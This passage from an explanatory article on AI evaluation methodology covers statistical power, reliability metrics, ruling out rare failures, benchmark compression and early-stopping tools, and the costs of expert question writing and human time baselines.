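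| Difference to detect | Questions per model, unpaired | Questions per model, paired (correlation 0.5) | Cost of both models, paired, at 51 cents a run | Cost of both models, paired, at $10 a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 200 | $200 | $3,900 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 785 | $800 | $15,700 |
| 3 points | 4,360 | 2,180 | $2,200 | $43,600 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 19,600 | $20,000 | $392,000 |

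In Miller's own example, detecting a 3-point difference takes only 969 questions, which led him to suggest at least 1,000 for a new benchmark. The example assumes the evaluator knows the model's exact probability of answering each question correctly, so it leaves out random variation in the model's answers to the same question. An evaluator who sees only one pass or fail per question should use the larger numbers.

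The assumed correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable default. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the standard error of a paired difference was usually about the same as that of one model's score. A correlation of 0.5 produces this result when the two models have equal success rates.

Few agent benchmarks have as many as 2,180 tasks. With one run per task, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power is about 6 points for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and about 20 points for 48 tasks. This helps explain why the 14.6-point gap on SWE-bench Verified Mini in the previous cost comparisons was not statistically significant.

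Repeats are worth more in a paired comparison than in estimating a single model's score. Pairing cancels much of the difference in difficulty between questions, but the luck of each run is separate for each model and doesn't cancel. In most of Wang's comparisons, this luck was the larger part of what remained. In the running example, pairing two models with a correlation of 0.5 leaves a between-task variance of 0.05 and a within-task variance of 0.20:

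| Plan for each model | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the paired difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 100 tasks, five runs each | 4.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 500 tasks, one run each | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |

Adding new tasks is still better value if they are available, but running each task five times now reduces the error by 40%. Detecting a 3-point difference takes 2,180 tasks with one run each or 785 tasks with five runs each. The second plan needs 3,925 runs per model, so at $10 a run, comparing two models costs $78,500 instead of $43,600.

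On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, Wang estimates that the difference between two models must be about 11 points to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison of single runs. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. These thresholds don't include the extra margin needed for 80% power. Repeated runs help less at low temperatures. On one code benchmark, at a temperature of 0.2, differences between questions contributed more error than variation between runs.

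*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a power analysis from Bjarnason's study that applies to teams that care only about the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine passes, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. These numbers match the formula if identical passes have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and each of the two agents gets that many passes. A 1- or 2-point gain claimed from single passes is therefore very weak evidence of a real improvement. At the $3.31 per run calculated earlier from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs, the nine-pass comparison would cost about $29,800 and the 36-pass comparison about $119,000.

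### Success at least once and success every time

Two agents with the same average score can differ in how reliably they repeat a success. Suppose one agent has a 60% chance of solving each task, while another always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both average 60% on a single pass. Over eight runs per task, the first agent succeeds at least once on 99.9% of tasks but succeeds all eight times on only 1.7%. The second gets 60% on both measures.

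The first measure, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and the second, *pass^k*, is the chance that all k succeed. *Pass@k* is relevant when failures do little harm and the user can recognise a correct answer, or when an attacker can keep trying. *Pass^k* matters for an agent that issues refunds or files tax forms without supervision.

If the team has m runs of a task and c of them succeeded, it can estimate both measures for any k up to m:

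> at least one of k = 1 − C(m − c, k) ÷ C(m, k)
>
> all k = C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The team then averages the results over the tasks. With six successes in ten runs and k = 2, the chance that at least one of the two runs succeeds is 1 − 6/45, or 87%, and the chance that both succeed is 15/45, or 33%.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced the all-k measure with simulated customer service. GPT-4o, then the best model they tested, solved about 60% of the retail tasks on a single run but fewer than 25% on all eight. Eight passes through the 115 tasks cost about $560 at the reported 61 cents per task. (The paper also puts a single pass at around $200, which doesn't fit its own figures.)

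That result is history, but Srivastava (2026), in *CFAgentBench*, found a similar drop in June 2026. Three open-weight models did 40 construction-finance tasks five times each, at a temperature of zero:

| Model | Average success on one run | Success on all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54% | 40% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 30% |

DeepSeek had the highest average but not the highest all-five score. With only 40 tasks, the margins are about 15 points either way, so the study can't establish which model is best on either measure. The drop from each model's average to its all-five score is better supported because both scores come from the same tasks. All 600 runs cost $5.14. Srivastava estimates that one model's 200 runs would cost about $57 at Claude Opus 4.8's list price, before cache discounts, if that model used as many tokens as DeepSeek.

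A higher average doesn't always bring more consistency. DeepSeek lost the largest share of its successes when tasks had to be solved repeatedly, but in Bjarnason's study the stronger agent lost a smaller share. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run, 52.9% at least once in five runs and 15.5% on all five. On the same measures, Devstral-2 solved 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 to see whether newer models are becoming more reliable. They used GAIA's research questions and 26 τ-bench airline tasks with verified answers. They ran each task five times, tried five rewordings of it, simulated tool failures and changed data formats. If each rewording took one pass, and the tool failures and format changes took one pass each, the total is 12 passes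 per model.

Their twelve metrics cover consistency, robustness to disturbances, the model's ability to predict its own failures, and the severity of its mistakes. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, though models became noticeably better at judging how confident they should be. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team measured consistency of outcomes by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if half succeed. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect score, so this metric should be reported with accuracy. The study used only one scaffold per benchmark, and its 26 airline tasks are too few to distinguish models with similar scores.

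Measuring reliability is expensive because each repeat adds the cost of another full run. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that running everything eight times would have raised the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from $40,000 to about $320,000. If its tasks had the variances in the running example, the extra $280,000 would narrow the margin around each model's average score by only 19%. Repeats would be a poor way to make the averages more precise, but they would show how often agents succeed eight times in a row, which single runs can't.

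A team can estimate reliability for much less by repeating only a sample of the tasks. Suppose it runs 500 tasks once, then runs a random 100 of them seven more times. At $10 per run, this costs $12,000, while running all 500 tasks eight times costs $40,000. If the agent succeeds all eight times on 25 of the 100 tasks, the estimate for the full set is 25%, with a 95% margin of error of about ±8.5 percentage points. Adaptive stopping, which Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* applies to AI evaluations, could further reduce the number of runs.

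### Ruling out rare failures

Some failures matter even if they are very rare, such as an agent deleting a customer's database. A test that finds none doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the *rule of three*:

> if n runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence

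A hundred clean runs rule out only rates above about 3%. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, those 100 runs would have had a 90% chance of showing nothing wrong. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost at 51 cents a run | Cost at $10 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $153 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $1,530 | $30,000 |
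| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $15,300 | $300,000 |

These are minimum costs, because a single failure raises the upper limit on the true failure rate. With one failure in 3,000 runs, the limit is about 1.6 in 1,000, and the team would need about 4,740 runs in total, with no second failure, to lower it to 1 in 1,000.

The runs also have to resemble the situations the evaluator is worried about. Three thousand runs of a single prompt set a limit on the failure rate for that prompt only. Thirty prompts with 100 runs each are better, but if only certain prompts trigger the failure, those 3,000 runs may be little more informative than 30 independent tests. In that case, it is safer to run 3,000 different prompts once each.

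Failures that the judge model misses also weaken the result. If the judge detects only 80% of failures, 3,000 runs with no detected failures rule out failure rates above 1 in 800. Ruling out rates above 1 in 1,000 takes 3,750 such runs. The team can measure the judge's detection rate by giving it transcripts that contain known failures.

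## Cutting the cost without spoiling the result

Few teams can afford 3,000 agent runs at $10 each. They can save money by running fewer tasks, ending runs early or using a cheaper grader. Each shortcut adds its own error, which the usual margin of error does not include. How much that error matters depends on what the team wants to learn.

### Fewer questions

Many methods for choosing questions use *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams and aptitude tests. It gives each question a difficulty and a discrimination, and each model an ability:

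> chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Discrimination sets how steeply the chance rises with ability. Here are two models of slightly different ability on three questions with a discrimination of 2:

| Difficulty of the question | Model with ability 0 | Model with ability 0.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
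| −2 (easy) | 98% | 99% | 1 point |
| 0 (middling) | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| 2 (hard) | 2% | 5% | 3 points |

Most of the differences between models' scores come from questions of medium difficulty, so a team that only wants a ranking can drop many of the others. But to calculate how difficult a question is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones, the team needs answers from models it has already tested.

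The best-known application is tinyBenchmarks, from 2024. It groups questions on which earlier models behaved alike, keeps one question from each group and weights it by the size of the group. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, it cut the MMLU exam from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. At 51 cents a question, the cost would fall from $7,140 to $51. Random sampling alone would achieve most of that saving. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, a random sample of 100 questions is off by about 4 points on average, and a random sample of 400 by about 2. Careful selection therefore cut the number of questions needed by a factor of about four, and the rest of the saving came from MMLU having far more questions than this level of precision requires.

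Flash-HELM, from 2023, saves money by testing weak models less thoroughly. Every model takes a small test, and only the top scorers take larger ones. Suppose 30 models each answer 100 questions, the best ten answer 900 more, and the best three answer another 9,000. That takes 39,000 answers, compared with 300,000 if every model answers all 10,000 questions. In tests on HELM, 100 to 200 times less computing gave nearly the same ranking, which would have cut the benchmark's bill from roughly $100,000 to between $500 and $1,000.

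*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found less encouraging results for subsets as small as 10 questions, which earlier work had recommended. At that size, no method could consistently rank two models that scored 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Reliably ranking similar models often took 250 questions, and with that many, a random sample did about as well as one chosen by a selection method.

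*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods of estimating a model's benchmark score from a subset of the questions, using 19 benchmarks. Taking a random sample and predicting the missing answers with regression beat most of the more elaborate methods. All the methods depended on the new model resembling earlier ones, and when it was stronger than those models, few beat the plain average of a random sample. Zhang and colleagues' own method consistently beat that average, but usually only slightly. They conclude that prediction fails for frontier models, where evaluators need it most.

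Work from 2026 mostly makes question selection simpler and more stable. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) tests BestRand, which looks for a random subset of questions that reproduces the full scores of a few models already tested. BestRand beat methods that learn which questions to pick when only a few tested models were available, and it stayed competitive when there were thousands. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) favours a standard statistical method that picks informative questions with little overlap. It chose more consistent sets of questions than its competitors when the training data changed. Neither result removes the problem with stronger models, so a plain random sample remains the safest choice for a new frontier model.

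### Agent tasks of middling difficulty

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, reduced agent benchmarks to tasks of middling difficulty, keeping only those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. On seven benchmarks, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, a saving of 2 to 3.5 times according to the Hugging Face survey. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the filter kept 21 of 50 tasks and saved about $94 of the $163 that a median pass costs.

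The filtered tasks preserved rankings well. The rankings they produced had an average correlation of 0.94 with the full rankings, where 1 means an identical order, and the lowest was 0.87. Random selection matched the filter on Terminal-Bench but did worse on CORE-Bench Hard, where only about 14 tasks remained. The filter's correlation there was 0.90, while random selection averaged 0.78 and fell to 0.59 in its worst draw.

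Agent benchmarks can't shrink as far as question sets because they start out small. A 140-fold cut leaves 100 of MMLU's questions but less than one of CORE-Bench Hard's 45 tasks. Agent tasks also overlap less. On Ndzomga's benchmarks, the average correlation between two tasks' results ranged from 0.03 to 0.30, so success on one task poorly predicts success on another. A new scaffold can change which tasks are hard, and every remaining task still requires a full run. The survey found no general way to compress benchmarks that involve training a model.

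The filter also distorts scores, even when it ranks agents correctly. Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy tasks, 30 middling ones and 10 hard ones:

| | Easy tasks solved | Middling tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Full score | Score on middling tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agent | 59 | 20 | 1 | 80% | 67% |
| Older agent | 57 | 12 | 0 | 69% | 40% |

The order is right, but both scores are too low and the gap has grown from 11 points to 27.

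Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, measured this error in November. They used published results to compare ways of choosing a fifth of a benchmark's tasks. One was a version of Ndzomga's filter that takes the tasks closest to a 50% success rate. Another was *category partition*, which sorts tasks by visible features such as type, software project and length, then takes tasks from each category in turn. These are the median errors in an agent's success rate, in percentage points:

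| Benchmark | Random tasks | Middling difficulty | Category partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.3 | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 3.0 | 20.4 | 3.6 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 9.3 | 31.1 | 4.4 |
| Online Mind2Web | 4.8 | 13.6 | 1.7 |
| USACO | 4.2 | 12.3 | 13.8 |

Asgari and colleagues used the raw score on the selected tasks. Ndzomga advises against this and recommends reporting rankings or using regression to predict the full score. But the regression's predictions also got worse with an unfamiliar scaffold, explaining 65% of the variation in scores instead of 90%.

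Category partition did well on most of these benchmarks. For GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, it cut the cost from $225 to $47 with an error of 0.8 points. But it failed on USACO, so teams have good reason to test it on their own benchmarks first.

A team looking for failures to fix can find them more efficiently by selecting tasks that seem hard than by sampling at random. When Asgari and colleagues had a judge model pick the SWE-bench Verified tasks it considered hardest, 53% of them exposed a failure, compared with 27% of random ones. However, the success rate on the selected tasks was off by about 26 percentage points as an estimate of the overall rate.

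Ndzomga's filter also needs full results from five to ten agents before it becomes useful, and closer to 15 before it is stable. A team that runs its first ten agents on all of SWE-bench Verified Mini and filters the tasks for the rest would save about 10% of the cost with 12 agents in total, and about 52% with 100. The filter doesn't work at all on SciCode, where only four of the 65 tasks are of medium difficulty.

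### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

A team can also keep every task and stop when further runs would add little. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, argue that fixed-size benchmarks are inefficient because evaluations have different goals. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute released optstop, an open-source tool that makes the stopping decision during an evaluation. Pilditch describes how it works:

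1. The team divides the evaluation into groups, usually one for each combination of model and task type, and sets a target precision. In the tests, the target was a 97% credible interval less than 5 points wide, or about ±2.5 points. A *credible interval* is the range that contains the true value with the stated probability, if the statistical model is right.
2. The tasks run in random order, and optstop recalculates the intervals as results arrive. It tracks both the repeated runs of each task and the average for the group.
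3. Under the precision rule, it stops when the interval is narrower than the target.
4. Under the stabilisation rule, it also stops if the interval has almost ceased to shrink. It fits a line to the recent widths and checks that the slope is close to zero and not getting steeper.
5. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. It also requires the line to be five times flatter.

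The last step guards against missing rare successes. As a rough illustration, suppose a model fails every run. Under the precision rule alone, the interval would be narrow enough, at less than 5 points, after about 70 failures. But a model with a true success rate of 1% has a 50% chance of failing 70 times in a row. The safeguard requires an interval of less than 1 point, which takes about 350 failures and reduces the chance of missing that model's successes to 3%. A model with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would still have a 70% chance of failing all 350 runs.

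The safeguard applies only to scores near zero. An agent that behaves safely in 99.9% of runs would not trigger it if safe behaviour counted as success. An evaluator looking for a rare failure should therefore score the failure as 1 and everything else as 0.

Pilditch tested optstop with three types of scoring at low, medium and high performance. Each of the nine tests had about 200 questions and ten runs per question. All the runs went ahead, while optstop recorded when it would have stopped:

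| Scoring | Benchmarks | Planned runs saved | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | MATH, GPQA Diamond, MMLU | 59% to 84% | 0.6 points |
| Grades from 0 to 10 | WritingBench | 57% to 92% | 0.1 points |
| Continuous scale | WritingBench | 93% to 97% | 1.1 points |

The largest change in any test was 2.2 points. Continuous scores saved the most because each one carries more information than a pass-or-fail result. The lowest success rate was about 5%, so these tests did not exercise the safeguard.

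The savings look large partly because they are measured against a plan of ten runs per question, which is generous. Running each question once would save 90% without special software. On the continuous scale, optstop stopped after 54 to 142 runs, before it had tried every question. Pilditch acknowledges that a team planning only one or two runs per question should expect to save much less.

An interval of ±2.5 points is also narrower than the full margin of error, because it leaves out random variation in which questions the benchmark contains. With the between-task variance of 0.15 from the earlier example, that variation alone produces a margin of ±5.4 points for 200 questions. In Pilditch's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

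### Ending a run when its outcome is clear

EarlyEval, from September 2026, saves money within individual runs. Shi and colleagues describe an agent that fixed a software bug at step 23 and then took 22 more steps testing the fix. Stopping at step 23 would roughly halve the steps. Each step resends the earlier ones, so if all steps are the same length, stopping there would also cut input tokens by almost three-quarters.

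EarlyEval learns to recognise such moments from recorded runs of other agents on the same benchmark. It trains two sets of decision trees, one to predict success and one to predict failure. The trees use signs such as repeated commands, error messages, test results and the time since the last edit. If a reference solution exists, they also use how closely the agent's work matches it. After every step, each predictor produces a confidence score, and if either score passes a threshold, EarlyEval ends the run and records the predicted result.

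Shi and colleagues collected more than 21,000 runs and always tested EarlyEval on an agent that was absent from its training data:

| Benchmark | Confidence threshold | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average error in an agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95% | 26% | 33% | 1.1 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75% | 63% | 82% | 4.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench, unfamiliar model | 90% | 25% | 43% | 2.1 points |
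| Terminal-Bench, unfamiliar scaffold | 85% | 18% | 29% | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 90% | 23% | 44% | 0.9 points |

At the 95% threshold, a $760 pass of GPT-5.5 through SWE-bench Verified would cost roughly $230 less. The ranking of the 16 agents barely changed, with three moving by one place.

Predictions of failure were much more reliable than predictions of success. With an unfamiliar scaffold on Terminal-Bench, 92% of predicted failures were correct, but only 69% of predicted successes were. A team can use the failure predictor alone, but its mistakes can only lower the score. With an unfamiliar model on the same benchmark, they lowered one agent's score by 4.6 points.

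Shi and colleagues recommend EarlyEval for comparing versions during development, not for final scores. Using it to test for dangerous capabilities would be especially risky, because the predictor learns to recognize failure from older agents, and a stronger agent might recover from a position in which they always failed.

### Mixing cheap and expensive graders

*Active evaluation* lowers the cost of grading by having a cheap grader mark every answer and an expensive one check some of them. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, combine the grades like this:

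> estimated score = average of (cheap grade + correction)
>
> correction = (expert grade − cheap grade) ÷ chance of being checked

A cheap grader can mark every answer while an expert checks a random sample. Unchecked answers keep the cheap grader's marks, but the expert's checks are used to correct the overall score. If the cheap grader passes 62% of all answers, and its pass rate on the sample is 7 points higher than the expert's, the corrected score is 55%. This removes the cheap grader's bias on average, though a small sample makes the correction noisy.

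For pass-or-fail grades, the best share of answers to check at random is:

> share to check = √((cheap price ÷ expert price) × disagreement ÷ (variance − disagreement))

Disagreement is the share of answers on which the graders differ, and the variance is p × (1 − p), where p is the success rate. Suppose a judge model costs 5 cents per answer and an expert costs $5, they disagree on 10% of answers, and half the answers are correct. The formula gives 8%. However, it ignores the cost of producing the answers. If each answer costs 51 cents, the team should add that to the cheap price, which raises the share to 27%. All three of these plans have a standard error of 2.5 points:

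| Plan | Answers | Expert grades | Grading cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert grades everything | 400 | 400 | $2,000 | $2,204 |
| Expert checks 8% | 2,200 | 180 | $1,008 | $2,130 |
| Expert checks 27% | 826 | 226 | $1,169 | $1,590 |

The plan with the lowest grading cost saves almost nothing overall because it needs so many more answers. If each answer came from a $10 agent run, the expert should grade all of them.

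The checks can also focus on answers where the cheap grader is likely to be wrong, as long as the formula uses each answer's chance of being checked. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on data from Chatbot Arena, a site that compares chatbots, by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1. A small model was the cheap grader, and the majority of ten verdicts from a larger model was the expensive grade. The method reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the usual grading budget.

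That result relied on settings learned from comparisons of other models. Without such data, the team had to start with 200 fully graded examples, and the gains were smaller. The cheap grader's estimates of its own uncertainty were also far from ideal, so targeted checks sometimes did little better than random ones.

### Sharing results

Reusing another group's results avoids the cost of a new run. Several groups often test the same model on the same benchmark but publish only a final score, which others can't build on. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, provides a common format for evaluation results, along with software that checks files and converts logs from tools such as HELM and Inspect. By April 2026, its public collection on Hugging Face had results from dozens of contributors.

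The Hugging Face survey, from the same coalition, argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all compression methods combined. It gives no calculation, and using a result twice only halves the cost per use, which is about what Ndzomga's filter achieves on agents. But sharing results adds no sampling error, and it makes the other shortcuts possible. Ndzomga's filter needs each agent's result on each task, and EarlyEval needs full transcripts. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, use earlier models' stored answers to predict a new model's score from fewer questions.

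Ndzomga asks benchmark operators to publish one simple file with a row for each agent and task, listing the result, model, scaffold and date. The file should also include reasoning effort and token budget. Publishing full transcripts requires more care because they can reveal the answers to a private test.

### Choosing a shortcut and checking it

A shortcut that ranks models well can still be useless for measuring how capable one of them is:

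| Purpose | Reasonable shortcut | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking many similar models | Middling tasks, or small tests first and larger ones for the leaders | Models a few points apart may change places |
| Comparing versions during development | EarlyEval, or a fixed subset of tasks | Small real gains disappear in the added error |
| Measuring an absolute success rate | A random sample, or optstop with enough tasks | A subset chosen by difficulty gives a biased score |
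| Ruling out a rare failure | A cheaper judge with a known detection rate | Fewer runs leave a higher failure rate possible |
| Testing a much stronger model or a new scaffold | None until one full evaluation is complete | Patterns from older agents may no longer hold |

Before relying on a shortcut, a team can test it on a full evaluation it has already paid for. It should set aside the strongest and newest model in its records, and use only older models' results to select tasks or train a predictor. It then applies the shortcut to the newest model's recorded results and compares the outcome with that model's full score. The team should set the largest acceptable error beforehand, so that it doesn't change the standard after a disappointing result.

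Suppose a model solved half of 500 tasks at a cost of $10 per task, and the team wants to save $4,000 next time by running only 100 tasks chosen at random. To see how much the score could change, the team draws 1,000 random sets of 100 tasks from the recorded results and scores each set, which requires no new model runs. About 95% of these scores will fall within 8.8 points of the score on all 500 tasks. If the team can accept an error of at most 3 points, it needs about 340 tasks and saves $1,600.

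Replaying optstop requires the results of every repeated run, and replaying EarlyEval requires the transcripts. AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends running a trial after the replay and before turning on live stopping. In the trial, the full evaluation runs as usual while optstop reports what it would have skipped. Inspect keeps a list of every skipped run, as AISI's *Early Stopping* explains, so a reviewer can check the savings.

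A successful replay is evidence only about models like those in the records. Ndzomga therefore recommends running the full benchmark occasionally, and choosing the tasks again if the correlation between the short and full rankings falls below 0.75. A sudden jump in success on the selected tasks is also a reason to run the full benchmark, because those tasks may have become too easy to tell new models apart.

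## Paying people to write questions, set baselines and grade

For demanding tasks, paying people to write the tasks or attempt them for comparison can cost far more than running the model. Sampling and early stopping don't lower this cost because they only reduce the number of model runs.

### Writing the questions

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, attracted writers with a $500,000 prize pool, which paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500 (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). That averages $200 per question in the final set, but at least 1,950 of those questions won nothing. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, which helped to draw nearly 1,000 contributors. An evaluator who can't offer co-authorship of a well-known paper would probably have to pay more than $200 per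 expert question.

The prize total also excludes most of the cost of checking the questions. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that leading models couldn't answer, and about 13,000 succeeded. Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each of these questions one to three reviews, and a second round of review kept about one in five for the final set. Assuming two 15-minute reviews per question at $50 an hour, the first round alone would cost $325,000.

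GPQA, the 2023 set of graduate-level science questions, paid writers bonuses when other experts answered their questions correctly and when skilled people from other fields got them wrong. Three of these non-experts tried each question with full access to the web, each spending over half an hour on average. For the 448 questions in the main set, that comes to more than 670 hours. Assuming a round $100 an hour, the non-experts' time would cost more than $150 per question, on top of pay for the writer and the expert checkers.

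OpenAI, FrontierMath's single large customer, commissioned 300 problems from Epoch AI, which recruited mathematicians to write them. A commission brings in money that prizes may not, but a customer who also receives the problems has an advantage over other developers.

Questions cost far less when contributors can collect them from existing exams. The team behind *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark from November, offers contributors co-authorship or this payment for up to 2,000 questions with answers:

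> payment = questions × (base rate + parsing bonus) × diversity multiplier

The base rate rises from 50 to 70 cents per question as the contribution grows. Contributors get another 5 cents per question if they have to parse the exam papers by hand, and 10% more in total if the questions span more than two fields. A contributor with 2,000 questions that meet both conditions would earn 2,000 × $0.75 × 1.10, or $1,650. Each further 1,000 questions adds only $50.

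Local wages affect the cost as much as the type of work does. *BanTMedQA* (2026), a benchmark of medical questions in Bangla, paid physicians 20 taka per reference answer and 5 taka per rating, or roughly 17 cents and 4 cents at 120 taka to the dollar. Physicians earned 400 to 600 taka an hour for writing answers, 16% to 73% more than a newly hired government physician in Bangladesh. That rate implies two to three minutes per answer. At $100 an hour, each answer would cost $3.33 to $5.

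Review can cost nearly as much as writing, even with cheap labour. For *LexPilot* (October 2026), a Chinese legal benchmark, 16 students wrote 800 requests for legal advice at $7 an hour, for a total of $560, or 70 cents per request. Two legal experts at $15 an hour then each spent 15 hours checking them, which cost another $450. The experts also wrote 72 requests as examples for later ones, at $2.92 each.

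For long projects, buying finished work is much cheaper than commissioning it. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* to test whether agents can do freelance jobs such as architecture, animation and data analysis. They report paying freelancers an average of $41 for each sample of past work, including the client's brief and the files. The 550 samples cost about $22,600. A little over 200 survived review and cleaning, so each usable one cost just over $100. The projects in the final benchmark had originally cost clients $633 on average.

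Some benchmarks need material that is expensive to buy. In July 2026 a company asked EquiStamp, a firm that builds and runs evaluations, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that his team would have to buy such flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Flaws for ten tasks would therefore cost $500,000 to $1 million, before the cost of building a test environment. One frontier AI company suggested that its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead. That might save money, but it would skew the benchmark towards flaws that this model is good at finding.

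### Measuring how long people take

A *human baseline* is people's measured performance on the same tasks. METR needs baselines for its time horizons, which it expresses in skilled-human time. The cost of measuring those times is:

> baseline cost = tasks × successful attempts per task × hours per attempt × hourly pay ÷ share of attempts that succeed

The division at the end assumes that a failed attempt takes as long, and pays as much, as a successful one.

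METR pays people $50 to $100 an hour to set baselines, plus bonuses worth $25 to $150 an hour, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). One bonus rewards success in proportion to the time spent, and another goes to whoever completes the task fastest. The bonuses encourage people to persist with hard tasks while still working quickly.

Experts made 71 attempts of up to 8 hours each at the seven tasks in METR's RE-Bench, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. That is at most 568 hours, which at METR's rates would cost between $28,400 with no bonuses and $142,000 with the largest ones. The experts also needed one to six H100 processors, which would add $1,420 to $8,520 at $2.50 an hour each. By comparison, the survey estimates that the hardware for one pass by a model costs $140 to $840.

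METR's first time-horizon study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), was several times larger. It used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours. At $50 to $250 an hour, that work would cost between $126,000 and $632,000. The total includes some of the RE-Bench attempts, so adding the two estimates would count those attempts twice.

Nearly all the time went into 558 attempts at the longer tasks, of which 286 succeeded. METR's own staff made the other 249 attempts, which were at tasks that take seconds. The longer tasks took about 4.5 hours per attempt, or 8.8 hours per success. For most of these tasks, METR calculates the length from successful attempts only, so a failed attempt costs money but isn't used in the calculation. Leaving out failures can also make a task look shorter than it is, because the people who gave up may be the ones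 who would have needed longest.

Checking the baseliners' work adds more hours. METR records their screens and audio and reviews the recordings for cheating, such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

The cost of a baseline rises at least in proportion to the length of the task. Here is the bill for 50 tasks with three people on each, at $100 an hour:

| Length of each task | Total hours | Cost if everyone succeeds | Cost of three successes per task if half of attempts fail |
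|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 150 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| 8 hours | 1,200 | $120,000 | $240,000 |
| 40 hours | 6,000 | $600,000 | $1,200,000 |
| 160 hours | 24,000 | $2,400,000 | $4,800,000 |

Longer tasks probably cost more than the table suggests, because people have more chances to fail or drop out. They also take longer to schedule. Few skilled engineers can set aside a month for a test, and those who can may not be typical of skilled engineers in general.

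Running the model can cost much less than the human baseline. If the token budget is 5% of the human cost, as in the earlier example, each 40-hour task gets $200, so one pass through all 50 tasks would cost at most $10,000. The baseline costs 60 times that, even if every human attempt succeeds.

The choice of people affects the result as well as the price. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on real issues from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If a maintainer needs two hours and earns $150 an hour, the rate METR paid experienced open-source developers in a different study, the baseline costs $300. A contractor at $100 an hour would need 10 to 36 hours and cost $1,000 to $3,600. The maintainer is cheaper, but a model that has never seen the software before is more like the contractor, and its success rate in the study matched the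 rate predicted from the contractors' times.

### Tasks too long to baseline

METR has avoided the largest of these bills in several ways. For RE-Bench, for example, it counts each task as 8 hours long instead of measuring how long people take to finish. A model succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for 7 to 9 hours. This caps the cost, but it doesn't measure how much better people would do with a full week.

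METR also estimated the length of 21 tasks in the 2025 study, partly from informal test runs and partly from similar tasks with measured times. Its 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, contains 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, but only five of them have measured lengths, none above 18.5 hours, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Estimates above that length can't be checked against measurements, so a time horizon of more than a day from this set of tasks depends heavily on the researchers' judgement.

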